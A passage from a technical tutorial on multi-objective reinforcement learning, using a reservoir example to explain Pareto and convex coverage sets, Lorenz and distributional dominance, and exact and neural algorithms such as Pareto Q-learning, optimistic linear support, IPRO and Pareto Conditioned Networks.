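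Medical treatment is the clearest case for ESR. Roijers and colleagues discuss a system that helps doctors choose drugs by weighing symptom relief against side effects. A mixture policy might give one patient the most relief and the worst side effects, and the next patient very little of either. The average over patients could look excellent, but each patient gets only one of the two treatments, and many people would object to choosing between them at random. For the reservoir, Hayes and colleagues rule out any policy with some chance of opening the gates and draining the lake onto the town below, however good its other outcomes are.

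A fixed schedule has the same problem as the coin toss. If the town followed B in seven of every ten seasons and D in the other three, it would get the same averages without randomness, but no season would be as balanced as one under C. Whether that matters depends on whether good seasons can make up for bad ones. Farmers may be able to save money from a wet year to get through a dry one, but a house flooded in a wet year still needs repairs even if the next year is dry.

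ESR also makes policies harder to find, because the best action can depend on the reward the agent has already received. In an example from Roijers and colleagues, utility is the lower of two totals and the agent must choose between a reward of (4,4) and one of (0,5). If it has received (3,3) so far, it should take (4,4) and finish with (7,7). If it has received (5,0), it should take (0,5), because (5,5) has a higher minimum than (9,4). A policy based only on the current state would choose the same way in both cases. In 2013 Roijers and colleagues knew of no work on MOMDPs that used ESR. More recently, *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, by Peng, Tian and Fain, extended the standard equations for optimal behaviour to include the time and the reward accumulated so far.

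### Asking for fewer policies

The Pareto front can be too large to compute, let alone read. *Approximation of Lorenz-Optimal Solutions in Multiobjective Markov Decision Processes* (Perny, Weng and colleagues, 2013) describes a task with N binary decisions in which every combination of choices leads to a different point on the front, so the front has 2^N points, or 1,024 for ten decisions.

One remedy is to tolerate small losses. An ε-approximate front contains, for every possible policy, one that is at most ε worse on each objective. With ε = 1, policies A, B and D are enough for the reservoir, because B is one point behind C on flood safety and ahead on water. With ε = 2, B and D are enough. Perny and colleagues use a proportional slack instead, under which x covers y if (1 + ε)xᵢ ≥ yᵢ on every objective i. The covering set then has at most about (log K / log(1 + ε))ⁿ policies, however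 many the task has, where K is the highest possible score and n is the number of objectives. For scores between 1 and 10 and a slack of 10%, there are about 25 steps per objective, so the limit is about 600 policies for two objectives and nearly 100 trillion for ten.

A small loss in scores can be a large loss in utility. Suppose the law requires a flood safety score of at least 6. With ε = 1, the engineer has dropped C, and the only remaining policy that complies is D, which supplies half as much water.

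Another remedy is to assume that the chooser wants fairness. Perny and colleagues introduced Lorenz dominance to MOMDPs from the economics of inequality. It rests on the transfer principle, according to which moving points from a higher score to a lower one is an improvement, provided that the amount moved is no larger than the gap between them. To compare two policies, the engineer sorts each one's scores from lowest to highest and takes running totals:

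L(v) = (v₍₁₎, v₍₁₎ + v₍₂₎, …, v₍₁₎ + … + v₍ₙ₎).

One policy Lorenz-dominates another if its vector of running totals Pareto-dominates the other's.

| Policy | Scores | Running totals |
|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 1) | (1, 11) |
| B | (8, 5) | (5, 13) |
| C | (6, 6) | (6, 12) |
| D | (3, 9) | (3, 12) |
| E | (4, 5) | (4, 9) |

B dominates A, D and E, which leaves B and C. In the task with ten decisions, only two of the 1,024 points are undominated, but Perny and colleagues also construct a task in which the number of undominated points still grows exponentially.

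Lorenz dominance treats the objectives as interchangeable. This is a strong assumption for water supply and flood safety, because it means that the two scales are comparable and that (10, 1) and (1, 10) are equally good. It makes more sense when each objective is the score of a person or group. On the farmers' and residents' scores from the stakeholder design, only B survives. *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance* (Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues, 2024) applies Lorenz dominance to planning transport lines in Xi'an and Amsterdam. Each objective is the share of travel demand that a line satisfies for one of up to ten groups of neighbourhoods. The groups differ in house prices, but their scores are all in the same unit.

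Michailidis and colleagues also let the chooser set how strictly the criterion applies. They compare the vectors λσ(v) + (1 − λ)L(v), where σ(v) is the sorted list of scores and λ is between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 the result is the Lorenz front, and raising λ can only add policies, all of them from the Pareto front. For the reservoir, any λ up to 0.5 leaves B and C, and any higher value restores A and D. They point out that some very unequal outcomes can remain even at λ = 0. For example, the running totals are (0, 8) for scores of (8, 0) and (3, 7) for scores of (3, 4), so neither dominates the other.

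The simplest way to shrink the set is to ask the chooser what they already know. Hayes and colleagues advise doing this first, since the algorithm may otherwise spend time on policies that nobody would choose. If the council is sure that flood safety matters at least as much as water, then w is at most 0.5 and A drops out of the convex coverage set. If its members disagree only over whether w should be 0.5 or 0.6, B is the only policy they need. A town that goes by the lower score has no w to bound, but it can set a minimum instead, such as a flood safety of 5, which removes A. However, a policy that just misses the minimum then loses to any policy that meets it, even one that is terrible in every other respect.

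Each of these assumptions settles part of the trade-off before anyone has seen a policy. If a council is wrong about its own bounds, it cannot discover the mistake by looking through the resulting set of policies.

### Asking for more

Someone who judges each outcome rather than the average may need a policy that is not on the Pareto front. *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Röpke, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) describes a patient who wants a treatment to be both effective and comfortable, and whose utility is the product of the two scores. One treatment gives (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal chances, and the other always gives (0.45, 0.45). The first Pareto-dominates the second because it averages 0.5 on both scores. But the product of its scores is always 0, while the second treatment's is always 0.2025. Pruning by averages would therefore remove the only treatment that is any use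 to this patient.

To avoid this, the engineer has to compare whole distributions of outcomes. In 2021 Hayes and colleagues still described a coverage set for ESR as an open problem. *Multi-Objective Coordination Graphs for the Expected Scalarised Returns with Generative Flow Models* (2022) uses a partial ordering called ESR dominance for this purpose. In *Distributional Pareto-Optimal Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Cai, Zhang and colleagues extended Pareto optimality to distributions, with applications such as autonomous driving in mind.

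Röpke and colleagues proposed the distributional undominated set, which contains every policy that no other policy distributionally dominates. Policy X distributionally dominates policy Y if, for every vector of thresholds, X is no more likely than Y to end at or below all of them at once, and X's distribution is strictly better on at least one objective taken alone. The set always includes the whole Pareto front, and in the example it includes both treatments.

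Its guarantee is narrower than the example suggests. For two objectives, Röpke and colleagues prove that the set contains a best policy under ESR if the utility function is strictly increasing and

∂²u/∂x₁∂x₂ ≤ 0,

meaning that more of one objective never makes the other more valuable. For the patient's product this quantity is 1, so their own patient falls outside the guarantee. A variation on the example shows that the gap is real. Suppose one treatment gives (1,1) or (0,0) with equal chances, and another gives (1.1, 0) or (0, 1.1). The second distributionally dominates the first, so the set drops the first. Yet the patient would much prefer it, with an average product of 0.5 against 0. A town that judges each season by its lower score would make the same choice and has the same problem.

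The distributional undominated set can also grow very large. Röpke and colleagues therefore define a smaller one, the convex distributional undominated set, which also leaves out policies that a mixture of others dominates. It gives the same guarantee and includes the convex hull, but it can miss policies on the Pareto front, so it suits only ESR.

### Picking a set

Hayes and colleagues recommend selecting an algorithm only after finding out what the chooser's preferences look like and which types of policy are acceptable. The following questions apply that advice to choosing a set.

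1. Is a weighted sum a safe assumption, for example because every objective has a market price? If so, ask for a convex coverage set.
2. If not, will people judge the policy by single runs? If so, keep the full distributions of outcomes and ask for the distributional undominated set, after checking whether the chooser might want objectives to be high together. If they might, prune as little as possible.
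3. If people will judge by averages, is a mixture acceptable? If so, a convex coverage set is again enough. If not, ask for a Pareto coverage set that includes non-stationary policies.
4. Is the set still too large? Then narrow it with bounds, minimums, a fairness assumption or some slack, but only those that the chooser has actually agreed to.

When the council cannot answer one of these questions, the larger set is the safer choice, because an unnecessary policy only adds computing and reading time. The town that judges each season by its lower score answers no to the first question and yes to the second. If each policy delivers the same scores every season, comparing distributions is the same as comparing value vectors, and the engineer should hand over A, B, C and D.

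## Computing the set exactly in small problems

The town that judges each season by its lower score needs A, B, C and D. So far the engineer has read their scores from a table, but in a real task she has to find the policies first. With five states and five actions in each, there are 5⁵ = 3,125 deterministic stationary policies. With thirty states there are nearly 10²¹, too many to score one at a time. In small problems, several algorithms find a complete set without trying every policy, and most come with a proof. But they do not all find the same set, and some can never return C.

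### Working backwards with sets of vectors

Dynamic programming solves an ordinary MDP by working backwards from its end, if the rewards and transition probabilities are known. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. When rewards are vectors, the next state may have no single best action, so the algorithm stores a set of vectors for each state and action instead of one number.

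Suppose the reservoir season consists of two decisions. In spring the operator either holds water back, which leaves a full lake, or releases it, which leaves a low one. In summer the operator picks a plan, and the available plans depend on the lake's level.

| Spring decision | Spring reward | Summer plan | Season total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | (3, 0) | (7, 1) | A (10, 1) |
| Hold | (3, 0) | (5, 5) | B (8, 5) |
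| Hold | (3, 0) | (3, 6) | C (6, 6) |
| Release | (1, 4) | (2, 5) | D (3, 9) |
| Release | (1, 4) | (3, 1) | E (4, 5) |

The algorithm starts with summer. Within each lake level, no plan dominates another, so it keeps all five. Adding the spring rewards turns the full-lake set into {A, B, C} and the low-lake set into {D, E}. The algorithm then merges the two sets and removes E, because B and C dominate it. E's summer plan is a sensible use of a low lake, and E is removed only when compared with plans that hold water back.

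D. J. White proposed this method in 1982. Van Moffaert and Nowé (2014), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning using Sets of Pareto Dominating Policies*, write it as

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) ⊕ γ Σ T(s′|s,a) V(s′), with V(s′) = ND(∪ Q(s′,a′)).

Here Q(s,a) is the set for action a in state s, R(s,a) is the expected immediate reward, and T(s′|s,a) is the probability of reaching s′. The sum runs over all next states s′, and the union covers all actions a′ in s′. ND removes every dominated vector, and ⊕ adds one vector to each member of a set.

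When the next state is random, the algorithm has to combine the sets of the possible next states. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state with the set {(7,1), (5,5)} or to one with {(2,5), (3,1)}. The agent can plan a different continuation for each state, so there are four combinations, with averages of (4.5, 3), (5, 1), (3.5, 5) and (4, 3). The first dominates the last, which leaves three. With n vectors in each of m possible next states, the algorithm forms nᵐ combinations before pruning.

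In tasks where the agent can return to a state, it may follow a different vector on each visit. White's method can therefore find non-stationary policies, such as the one that alternates between (3,0) and (0,3), but its sets can grow exponentially with the length of the task. Van Moffaert and Nowé mention a later variant that makes the agent repeat the same action whenever it returns to a state, but it works only if transitions are deterministic.

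### Keeping only the convex hull

The sets stay smaller if the algorithm keeps only vectors that score highest for some weights. Barrett and Narayanan (2008), in *Learning All Optimal Policies with Multiple Criteria*, do this with convex hull value iteration, which repeats the update

Q(s,a) ← E[r(s,a) + γ hull(∪ Q(s′,a′))]

until the sets settle. It shifts and scales hulls, adds them when chance decides the next state, and prunes the result each time.

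In the two-decision season, the algorithm keeps every summer plan in the first round. With a full lake, for example, (3,6) is the best plan for any w below 1/3. But anyone with such a low w should have released water in spring, so merging the spring sets removes C, along with E, and leaves {A, B, D}.

The method is correct because, for any fixed w, pruning always keeps at least one vector with the highest weighted score. Taking the highest score on each side of the update therefore gives the ordinary value iteration update for that w, so one run gives the same results as a separate run for every w. Barrett and Narayanan tested the method on a grid in which an agent fetches two resources and may cross two enemy squares. At each enemy square, the agent has a 10% chance of being attacked and losing everything it carries. Six policies were best for some weights, ranging from a safe trip for one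 resource to a trip for both that crosses both enemy squares.

They also describe a maze in which a guinea pig can reach one of four stashes, whose hay and carrot values are (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.7, 0.4). No choice of weights makes the last stash best, and they conclude that an optimal animal would never go there, but that is true only if the animal maximizes a weighted sum. Like policy C, the last stash is undominated, and a guinea pig that needs at least 0.65 of hay and then wants as much carrot as possible should choose it.

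Hull operations require more computation as the number of objectives grows. Barrett and Narayanan estimate that they multiply the computation needed for ordinary value iteration by up to the order of n^(2⌊d/2⌋), where n is the number of vectors on a hull and d is the number of objectives. This factor is 10,000 for ten vectors and four objectives. They expect the computation to be manageable for up to about five objectives, and they suggest limiting the weights in advance, since each limit roughly halves the hull computation on average.

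### Pareto Q-learning

Both methods require a model of the environment. Q-learning, a standard algorithm for a single reward, does without one. After each step the agent moves its stored estimate a little towards what it has just observed:

Q(s,a) ← (1 − α)Q(s,a) + α(r + γ max Q(s′,a′)),

where α is the learning rate. With sets, it is unclear which stored vector should move towards which new one. Labelling matching vectors does not help for long, because new vectors appear as the agent explores and old ones become dominated as estimates improve.

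Van Moffaert and Nowé avoid the matching problem by storing the immediate reward and the future separately. Each time the agent takes action a in state s, receives r and arrives in s′, it makes two updates:

R(s,a) ← R(s,a) + (r − R(s,a)) / n(s,a);

N(s,a) ← ND(∪ Q(s′,a′)).

The count n(s,a) is the number of times the agent has tried action a in state s. The agent computes the set only when needed, as Q(s,a) = R(s,a) ⊕ γN(s,a).

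Suppose the spring reward for holding water varies from year to year and has averaged (3.2, 0.1) over ten springs. The estimated totals for A, B and C are then (10.2, 1.1), (8.2, 5.1) and (6.2, 6.1). If the eleventh spring's reward is (1, −1), the average becomes (3, 0), which corrects all three totals at once. If the agent later discovers another summer plan, it adds that plan to the list. When the next state is random, the agent keeps a separate average and list for each possible next state and weights them by how often that state has occurred.

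The agent also needs a way to choose actions while it learns. Van Moffaert and Nowé tested three methods: preferring the action whose set has the largest hypervolume, preferring the one with the most undominated vectors, and choosing at random among actions with at least one undominated vector. In a grid world with random slips, the agent kept favouring some parts of the front under the first two methods, even though no policy there was better than the rest, and some estimates stopped receiving updates. Choosing at random avoided this.

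The best-known test of Pareto Q-learning is Deep Sea Treasure, in which a submarine trades time against the value of the treasure it reaches. Ten policies are on the Pareto front, but because of the front's shape, a weighted sum is highest only at the two ends. Q-learning with ten evenly spaced weightings found only those two policies, one that takes a treasure worth 1 after one step and one that takes a treasure worth 124 after 19. Pareto Q-learning with random picking found all ten, though it was slower than the weighted-sum method at first.

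Van Moffaert and Nowé give no formal proof of convergence. They argue that White's repeated pruning converges and that the average rewards obviously do too. This is plausible as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The algorithm needs a table entry for every state and action, so larger problems need neural networks. To carry out one of the policies, the agent has to keep track of which vector it is following.

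### Optimistic linear support

An engineer can also call an ordinary solver with different weights, leaving it unchanged, instead of carrying sets through every step. The weights are hard to choose. If she tries w = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, she solves the problem many times and still can't be sure she hasn't missed a policy that is optimal only at a weight between two of those values.

Roijers, Whiteson and Oliehoek (2015), in *Computing Convex Coverage Sets for Faster Multi-objective Coordination*, introduced optimistic linear support, which chooses the weights so that a finite number of runs is enough to compute the set. They designed it for teams that make one joint decision, such as which mine each village's van should drive to, but it works with any exact solver for a single reward, including one for MDPs.

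The algorithm first solves the problem at the extreme weights. In the reservoir example, w = 1 gives A and w = 0 gives D. A and D tie at w = 8/15, where both score 5.8. This weight is called a corner weight, and the algorithm solves the problem there next.

| Solve | w | Best score so far | Highest score still possible | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | – | A, 10 |
| 2 | 0 | – | – | D, 9 |
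| 3 | 8/15 | 5.8 | 9.53 | B, 6.6 |
| 4 | 4/9 | 6.33 | 7 | Nothing better |
| 5 | 2/3 | 7 | 7.57 | Nothing better |

The fourth column shows why the algorithm is called "optimistic". The first two solves prove that no policy scores above 10 on water or above 9 on flood safety. A policy with (10, 9) would be consistent with both limits and would score 9.53 at w = 8/15, so there may be a lot to gain at that weight. The third solve finds B and proves that no policy can score above 6.6 there. B ties with D at w = 4/9 and with A at w = 2/3, where the most any policy could still score is 7 and 7.57 respectively. The possible improvement is about 9.5% of the highest possible score at 4/9 and 7.5% at 2/3, so the algorithm tries 4/9 first. Solving at both weights finds nothing better, and the algorithm stops with A, B and D.

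The algorithm can stop once no policy improves on the best score so far at any corner weight, because of a theorem that Cheng proved in 1988 for a related planning problem. Between two neighbouring corner weights, the best score so far and the score of any missing policy are both straight lines in w, so the gap between them is largest at one end. A policy that doesn't improve on the best score at any corner therefore can't improve on it anywhere.

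With two objectives, a set of n policies takes at most n solves to find and n − 1 more to confirm, for a total of five for the reservoir. With three objectives, there are about twice as many corner weights as policies. An engineer who can tolerate a 10% shortfall can stop after the third solve, because the shortfall at either remaining tie can't be larger than that. If the council is sure that w is at most 0.5, she can start by solving at 0 and 0.5, which gives D and B. She then checks the weight where they tie, 4/9, and is finished after three solves.

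*Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization* (2023) adapts linear support to reinforcement learning in an algorithm called GPI-LS. GPI-LS also finishes after finitely many rounds, because it never tests the same corner weight twice and a finite problem has finitely many corner weights. *Linear Support* in MORL-Baselines, a public software library, implements both linear support and GPI-LS and lets the user set a minimum improvement per round.

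Linear support would not return C even with more precision, because C is not the best policy for any w. An engineer may well choose a convex method for its speed. In a test with 100 vans, a method from Roijers and colleagues that prunes to the convex hull took about 5.9 seconds, while the corresponding Pareto method took 21. But unless the town accepts mixtures, choosing a convex method also means assuming that the town's preferences are a weighted sum, and the council may never learn that anyone made that assumption.

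### Finding policies such as C

A policy like C requires a different way of scoring. The Tchebycheff function from the previous section selects the policy v that minimises

max wᵢ(zᵢ − vᵢ) + ρ Σ wᵢ(zᵢ − vᵢ),

where z is the ideal point, the maximum and the sum run over the objectives i, and ρ is a very small positive number. With z = (10, 9), and ignoring the tiny second term, D is best for w below 0.3, C between 0.3 and 0.5, B between 0.5 and 0.8, and A above 0.8.

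Trying several weights does not guarantee a complete set. An engineer who uses 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1 gets D twice, then B and A, and cannot tell from these results that C is missing. Because the function is nonlinear, a standard solver may also miss the best policy even with the right weights. In Van Moffaert and Nowé's Deep Sea Treasure test, Q-learning with this function reached a hypervolume of 957, which is higher than the 768 for weighted sums but lower than that of the full front.

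In *Divide and Conquer*, Röpke, Reymond and colleagues (2024) deal with the first problem by tracking where undiscovered policies could still be. Their algorithm, Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation (IPRO), relies on a subroutine called a Pareto oracle. The oracle takes a point, the referent, and either returns a Pareto-optimal policy that is better than the referent on every objective or reports that none exists.

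For the reservoir, IPRO first maximises each objective, which gives A and D and the ideal point (10, 9). It then minimises each objective to get the lower limit (3, 1). Every policy on the front must lie in the rectangle between these two points. With the lower limit as the first referent, the oracle returns B.

This answer rules out two regions: policies that B dominates, which nobody needs, and policies that beat B on both objectives, which can't exist because B is Pareto-optimal. Two smaller rectangles remain, one with more water and less safety than B and one with more safety and less water. The second is larger, so IPRO searches there next, using its lower corner (3, 5) as the referent, and finds C. When the oracle finds no policy above a referent, IPRO rules out the whole region above it.

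| Query | Referent | Oracle's answer | Largest remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | A and D already found | 7 |
| 1 | (3, 1) | B | 4 |
| 2 | (3, 5) | C | 3 |
| 3 | (3, 6) | None | 2 |
| 4 | (8, 1) | None | 1 |
| 5 | (6, 5) | None | 0 |

The last column gives the distance that IPRO guarantees after each query. Every undiscovered policy on the front is within that distance of some policy already in the set, on every objective. The engineer can therefore stop at any time and tell the council how much it could be missing. If a gap of one point is acceptable, she can stop after the fourth query.

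Röpke and colleagues prove that with a positive tolerance τ, IPRO finishes after finitely many queries. If kᵢ is the range of objective i divided by τ, rounded up, the limit is

∏ kᵢ − ∏ (kᵢ − 1).

For the reservoir with τ = 1, the ranges are 7 and 8, so the limit is 56 − 42 = 14 queries. For ten objectives with ten steps each, the limit is about 6.5 billion queries. With zero tolerance, IPRO converges to the exact front, but possibly only as the number of queries goes to infinity.

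To build an oracle, they turn the Tchebycheff function around, so that it measures how far a policy rises above the referent r instead of how far it falls short of the ideal:

s(v) = min λᵢ(vᵢ − rᵢ) + ρ Σ λᵢ(vᵢ − rᵢ).

The factors λᵢ put the objectives on a common scale. For the first query they are 1/7 and 1/8. Leaving out the small second term, B scores 0.5 and C scores 0.43, so B comes first. If ρ is zero, (1, 2) and (1, 1) have the same minimum, and the oracle may return (1, 1), which is dominated. If ρ is positive, the oracle always returns a Pareto-optimal policy, but that policy may lie outside the region IPRO queried.

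The guarantee depends on how accurate the oracle is. If the policy may randomise and the engineer has a complete model of a finite problem, an exact oracle runs in polynomial time. For deterministic policies that use memory, exact search is intractable in general, so Röpke and colleagues trained neural networks as approximate oracles. If a later answer from the oracle contradicts an earlier one, IPRO corrects the mistake and replays the steps that followed.

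In Deep Sea Treasure, two of the three versions of IPRO found the complete front in every run, while GPI-LS missed policies, as any convex method must. In Minecart, a mining task whose front suits weighted sums, GPI-LS came closer to the full front. Its largest gap was 0.42, against 0.54 for the best version of IPRO. IPRO tends to need more experience than methods that learn several policies at once, because it learns one policy per query.

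### Walking along the front

If the chooser accepts randomised policies and judges them by their average returns, the Pareto front has a simple geometry that an algorithm can exploit. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024) prove in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* that the value vectors of all policies, including randomised ones, fill a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces. Each corner is the value vector of a deterministic policy, and the policies at neighbouring corners on the front almost always differ in the action for just one state.

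Their algorithm therefore solves a single-reward problem only once, to find a policy at one corner of the front. It then scores every policy that differs from this one in a single state. With five states and five actions, there are 20 of these out of 3,125 policies. The algorithm discards the dominated ones, builds the convex hull of the rest together with the current policy, keeps the faces that belong to the front, and repeats from each new corner. It runs one round for each corner of the front.

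In the two-decision season, changing D to hold water in spring turns it into B only if D's instructions for a full lake, which D never uses, match B's. If they match C's, the same change turns D into C. Li and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by assuming that the task can start in any state, so that every instruction affects the score.

Linear support returns only the corners of the surface. With three or more objectives, the faces between the corners are not immediately apparent, so an engineer who wants the whole surface must do further work to find them. Li and colleagues' method finds the faces while it searches for the corners.

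*Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* extends the geometry to long-run averages in 2026, for finite problems in which every stationary policy eventually settles into a single set of recurring states. It also gives an exact formula for reaching any point between two neighbouring corners. Suppose policies 1 and 2 differ only in state i, and ν₁ and ν₂ are the shares of time they spend there. To get a fraction b of the first policy's results and 1 − b of the second's, the agent should take the first policy's action in state i with probability

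α = bν₁ / (bν₁ + (1 − b)ν₂).

For example, suppose B and D differ only in what they do when the lake is half full, which happens on 20% of days under B and 10% under D. To average their scores equally, the operator should follow B on two-thirds of the visits to that state, not half, because the lake returns to that level sooner under B.

Some problems have a structure that lets the search run with very little computation. The 2026 paper studies a sensor that has to balance accuracy against how often it transmits over an unreliable channel. Every corner of the front comes from a threshold rule, under which the sensor transmits once its last successful update reaches a certain age. An engineer can therefore find the front by evaluating thresholds one at a time, without solving any MDPs. In one setting, the same threshold was best for every penalty per transmission between 108.7 and 178.1, so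 an engineer who varied the penalty in small steps would have found that one policy repeatedly.

These fronts are exact only for decision-makers who judge policies by their average outcomes. A town that needs every season to be balanced would want C, but the surface omits C because it lies inside the polytope.

### Comparing the methods

For the reservoir town, White's method is enough if the engineer has a reliable model and the season has only a few decisions. Without a model, Pareto Q-learning is the natural choice for a small problem. IPRO is more attractive when the sets of vectors would grow too large, or when the council wants to know, before the search is complete, how much it could be missing.

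| Method | What it needs | What it returns | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| White's dynamic programming | A model of the task | Pareto coverage set, including non-stationary policies | Converges, but the sets may grow exponentially |
| Convex hull value iteration | A model of the task | Convex coverage set | Converges to a best policy for every weighting |
| Pareto Q-learning | Many episodes and a small table of states and actions | Pareto coverage set, including non-stationary policies | An informal argument for convergence |
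| Optimistic linear support | An exact solver for a single reward | Convex coverage set | Complete after finitely many solves, with an error bound if stopped early |
| Tchebycheff function with chosen weights | A solver that can handle nonlinear scores | The policies that are best for those weights | None that the set is complete |
| IPRO | A Pareto oracle for the permitted policies | Pareto front to within a tolerance | Finitely many queries for a positive tolerance, with an error bound after each |
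| Walking along the front | A model, and a chooser who accepts chance | The whole front, including the faces between corners | Exact, with one round per corner |

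## Learning the set with neural networks and language models

White's dynamic programming and Pareto Q-learning store a set of vectors for every action in every state. This works for a reservoir with two lake levels, but a real lake can be at any level, and a walking robot's state includes the angle and speed of every joint. No table can hold an entry for each of these states, so engineers replace the table with a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which they tune until its outputs are good. A trained network can often give reasonable outputs for states it wasn't trained on, because similar states tend to produce similar outputs.

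Sets of vectors are hard to represent with a neural network because the network has a fixed number of outputs, while the number of undominated vectors varies between state-action pairs. Felten, Talbi and Danoy (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition*, still describe this as a challenge. They add that an agent that learned such sets would have no obvious way to rank its actions during training, since the actions may be incomparable.

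Most researchers therefore go back to a utility function, which gives the network one score to improve, and vary the weights on the objectives. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé, 2022) mentions two early versions. In 2012 Castelletti, Pianosi and Restelli trained a value function that took these weights as an extra input. In 2016 Mossalam and colleagues used deep networks within optimistic linear support, with a separate training run for each corner weight. Researchers still use both designs, training either one network for all weightings or a population of separate networks.

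### A population of policies

The crudest population method trains one network at w = 0, another at 0.1, and so on. This wastes data, because each network starts from nothing and ignores what the others have experienced. Felten and colleagues propose a general scheme, MORL/D, for training the networks together:

1. Create n policies and give each one its own weights.
2. Run one of the policies and add what happens to a shared store of experience.
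3. Improve every policy on samples from the store, scoring each by its own weights.
4. Estimate each policy's value vector and copy the undominated policies into an archive.
5. Adjust the weights, let policies with similar weights exchange information, and return to step 2.

The engineer hands over the archive. Sharing should help because networks with similar parameters tend to have similar value vectors, so progress on one helps its neighbours. The archive also keeps policies that weren't training targets. With weighted sums, no network in the population is trained to reach C, but if one reaches C on its way to B, the archive keeps a copy because nothing dominates it.

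Step 5 can use a rule from Pareto simulated annealing, an older optimisation method. The rule compares a policy with its nearest undominated neighbour, multiplies the weight of each objective on which the policy does at least as well by 1.05, and divides the other weights by 1.05. Suppose B is training at w = 0.5 and its nearest neighbour is C. B has more water and less safety, so w rises to about 0.524 after the weights are rescaled to sum to 1. Repeating this pushes the two policies apart and spreads the set along the front.

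Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Discovery of Pareto Front for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, search for the gaps directly. Their algorithm, C-MORL, first trains a few policies at fixed weights. It then selects the policies whose neighbours on the front are furthest away and extends each one by raising one objective while keeping every other objective above a fraction β of its current level.

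Suppose the first stage has found A, B and D, and the algorithm extends B towards flood safety with β = 0.75. Water must then stay at 6 or more, and the safest policy that meets this condition is C. A constraint can therefore find a policy that no weighted sum selects. With β = 0.9, water would have to stay at 7.2 or more, and the search would stay at B. Real networks can usually change in smaller steps than this five-policy reservoir example allows, and β = 0.9 worked best in a test on a simulated walking robot.

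To enforce the minimums, C-MORL adds a penalty that grows without limit as an objective falls towards its minimum:

maximise Gₗ + (1/t) Σ log(Gᵢ − βGᵢ′).

Here Gₗ is the objective to raise, the sum runs over the other objectives, and Gᵢ′ is the level of objective i before the step. A larger t weakens the penalty and brings the solution closer to the constrained optimum, but requires more computation. Under suitable conditions, the solution falls short of that optimum by at most (n − 1)/t, where n is the number of objectives.

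C-MORL had the highest hypervolume on all ten tasks tested. On one of them, a building-heating task with nine objectives, three of the five other methods failed to finish within 100 hours. C-MORL handles many objectives better because its running time grows only in proportion to their number. But it still has to divide its training among the policies, so on a hopping-robot task with a fixed training budget, starting with eleven policies gave a lower hypervolume than starting with six.

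In both schemes the engineer chooses the starting weights. Hu and Luo (2024), in *PA2D-MORL*, use evenly spaced weights only for a warm-up and then compute new ones from the gradients. The gradient gᵢ is the change in the network's parameters that raises objective i fastest. Their method looks for the shortest weighted average of these gradients:

minimise ‖Σ αᵢgᵢ‖², with every αᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ αᵢ = 1.

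Suppose a policy has two parameters, and the gradient is (2, 0) for water and (0, 1) for flood safety. The shortest weighted average of these gradients is (0.4, 0.8), with weights α = (0.2, 0.8). A small step in this direction improves both objectives at the same rate, 0.8 per unit. The training algorithm uses these weights for a while. They come from the gradients at the policy's current parameters, not from anyone's priorities, so the method can improve a poor policy without favouring either objective in advance. If the gradients point in opposite directions, the shortest average is zero and no small change improves both objectives. The policy may then be on the Pareto front, or it may be stuck at a local optimum.

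To keep the population spread out, Hu and Luo divide the objective space into sectors and train a policy picked at random from the better ones in each. After the first third of training, half of the updates go to policies at the ends of the front and on either side of its largest gaps. The method had the highest average hypervolume on all seven simulated robots. Its lead was clear on some (5.74 million against 4.85 million on a two-legged walker) and tiny on others (5.787 million against 5.782 million on a running robot). Hu and Luo compared it only with methods from 2020 or earlier, so these results don't show how it performs against C-MORL.

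### One policy that takes the weights as input

With a population, the chooser can pick only from the trained policies. A preference-conditioned policy is a single network that takes w as an input along with the state, so the chooser can set any value of w. Training usually involves an actor network, which picks actions, and a critic network, which predicts the total reward those actions will lead to. With several objectives, the critic outputs a vector Q(s, a, w) containing the expected total reward for each objective.

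At the start of each episode, the algorithm draws w at random and keeps it fixed until the end. It stores every step as a state, an action, a reward vector and a next state. None of the rewards depends on w, so the algorithm can reuse the step for other weightings. It draws a stored step and a fresh w, computes the action a′ that the actor would take next under that w, and moves the critic's prediction towards

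r + γQ(s′, a′, w).

Suppose the store contains one spring in which the operator held water back, earning (3, 0) and leaving a full lake. Ignoring discounting, the critic's target is (3, 0) plus the value of the best summer plan for a given w. The best plan is worth (7, 1) at w = 0.9, (5, 5) at w = 0.6 and (3, 6) at w = 0.2. This one spring therefore gives the critic targets for A, B and C, which are (10, 1), (8, 5) and (6, 6) respectively.

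The actor then shifts towards actions with a higher predicted utility. At w = 0.2, holding water leads to (6, 6), which scores 6.0, and releasing it leads to (3, 9), which scores 7.8, so the actor learns to release water. A critic with a single output would be enough for weighted sums, but other utility functions require a separate total for each objective.

After training, the engineer can move w through its range in small steps and list the results, which gives the council a set to look through. But Liu and colleagues warn that different weightings can pull the shared parameters in conflicting directions, and that the network may return a dominated policy for a weighting it did not train on. The council gets no warning of a bad result, because the network produces some behaviour for every w.

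### Asking for a result instead of setting weights

Reymond and colleagues' Pareto Conditioned Network (PCN) instead takes as input the return the chooser wants (one number for each objective) and the number of steps in which to reach it.

PCN learns from its own past behaviour, good or bad. It starts with a few random episodes. After each episode, it labels every step with the total rewards that followed and the number of steps remaining. If holding water in spring led to a total of (6, 6) over two steps, "hold" becomes the correct answer when the target is (6, 6) in two steps. The network learns to predict these answers the way an image classifier learns to label pictures.

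As the agent acts, it subtracts what it has already earned from the requested return. Suppose the town asks for (6, 6). The agent holds water and earns (3, 0), so it needs (3, 6) from the one remaining step and chooses the third summer plan. The town can therefore request C as easily as any other policy.

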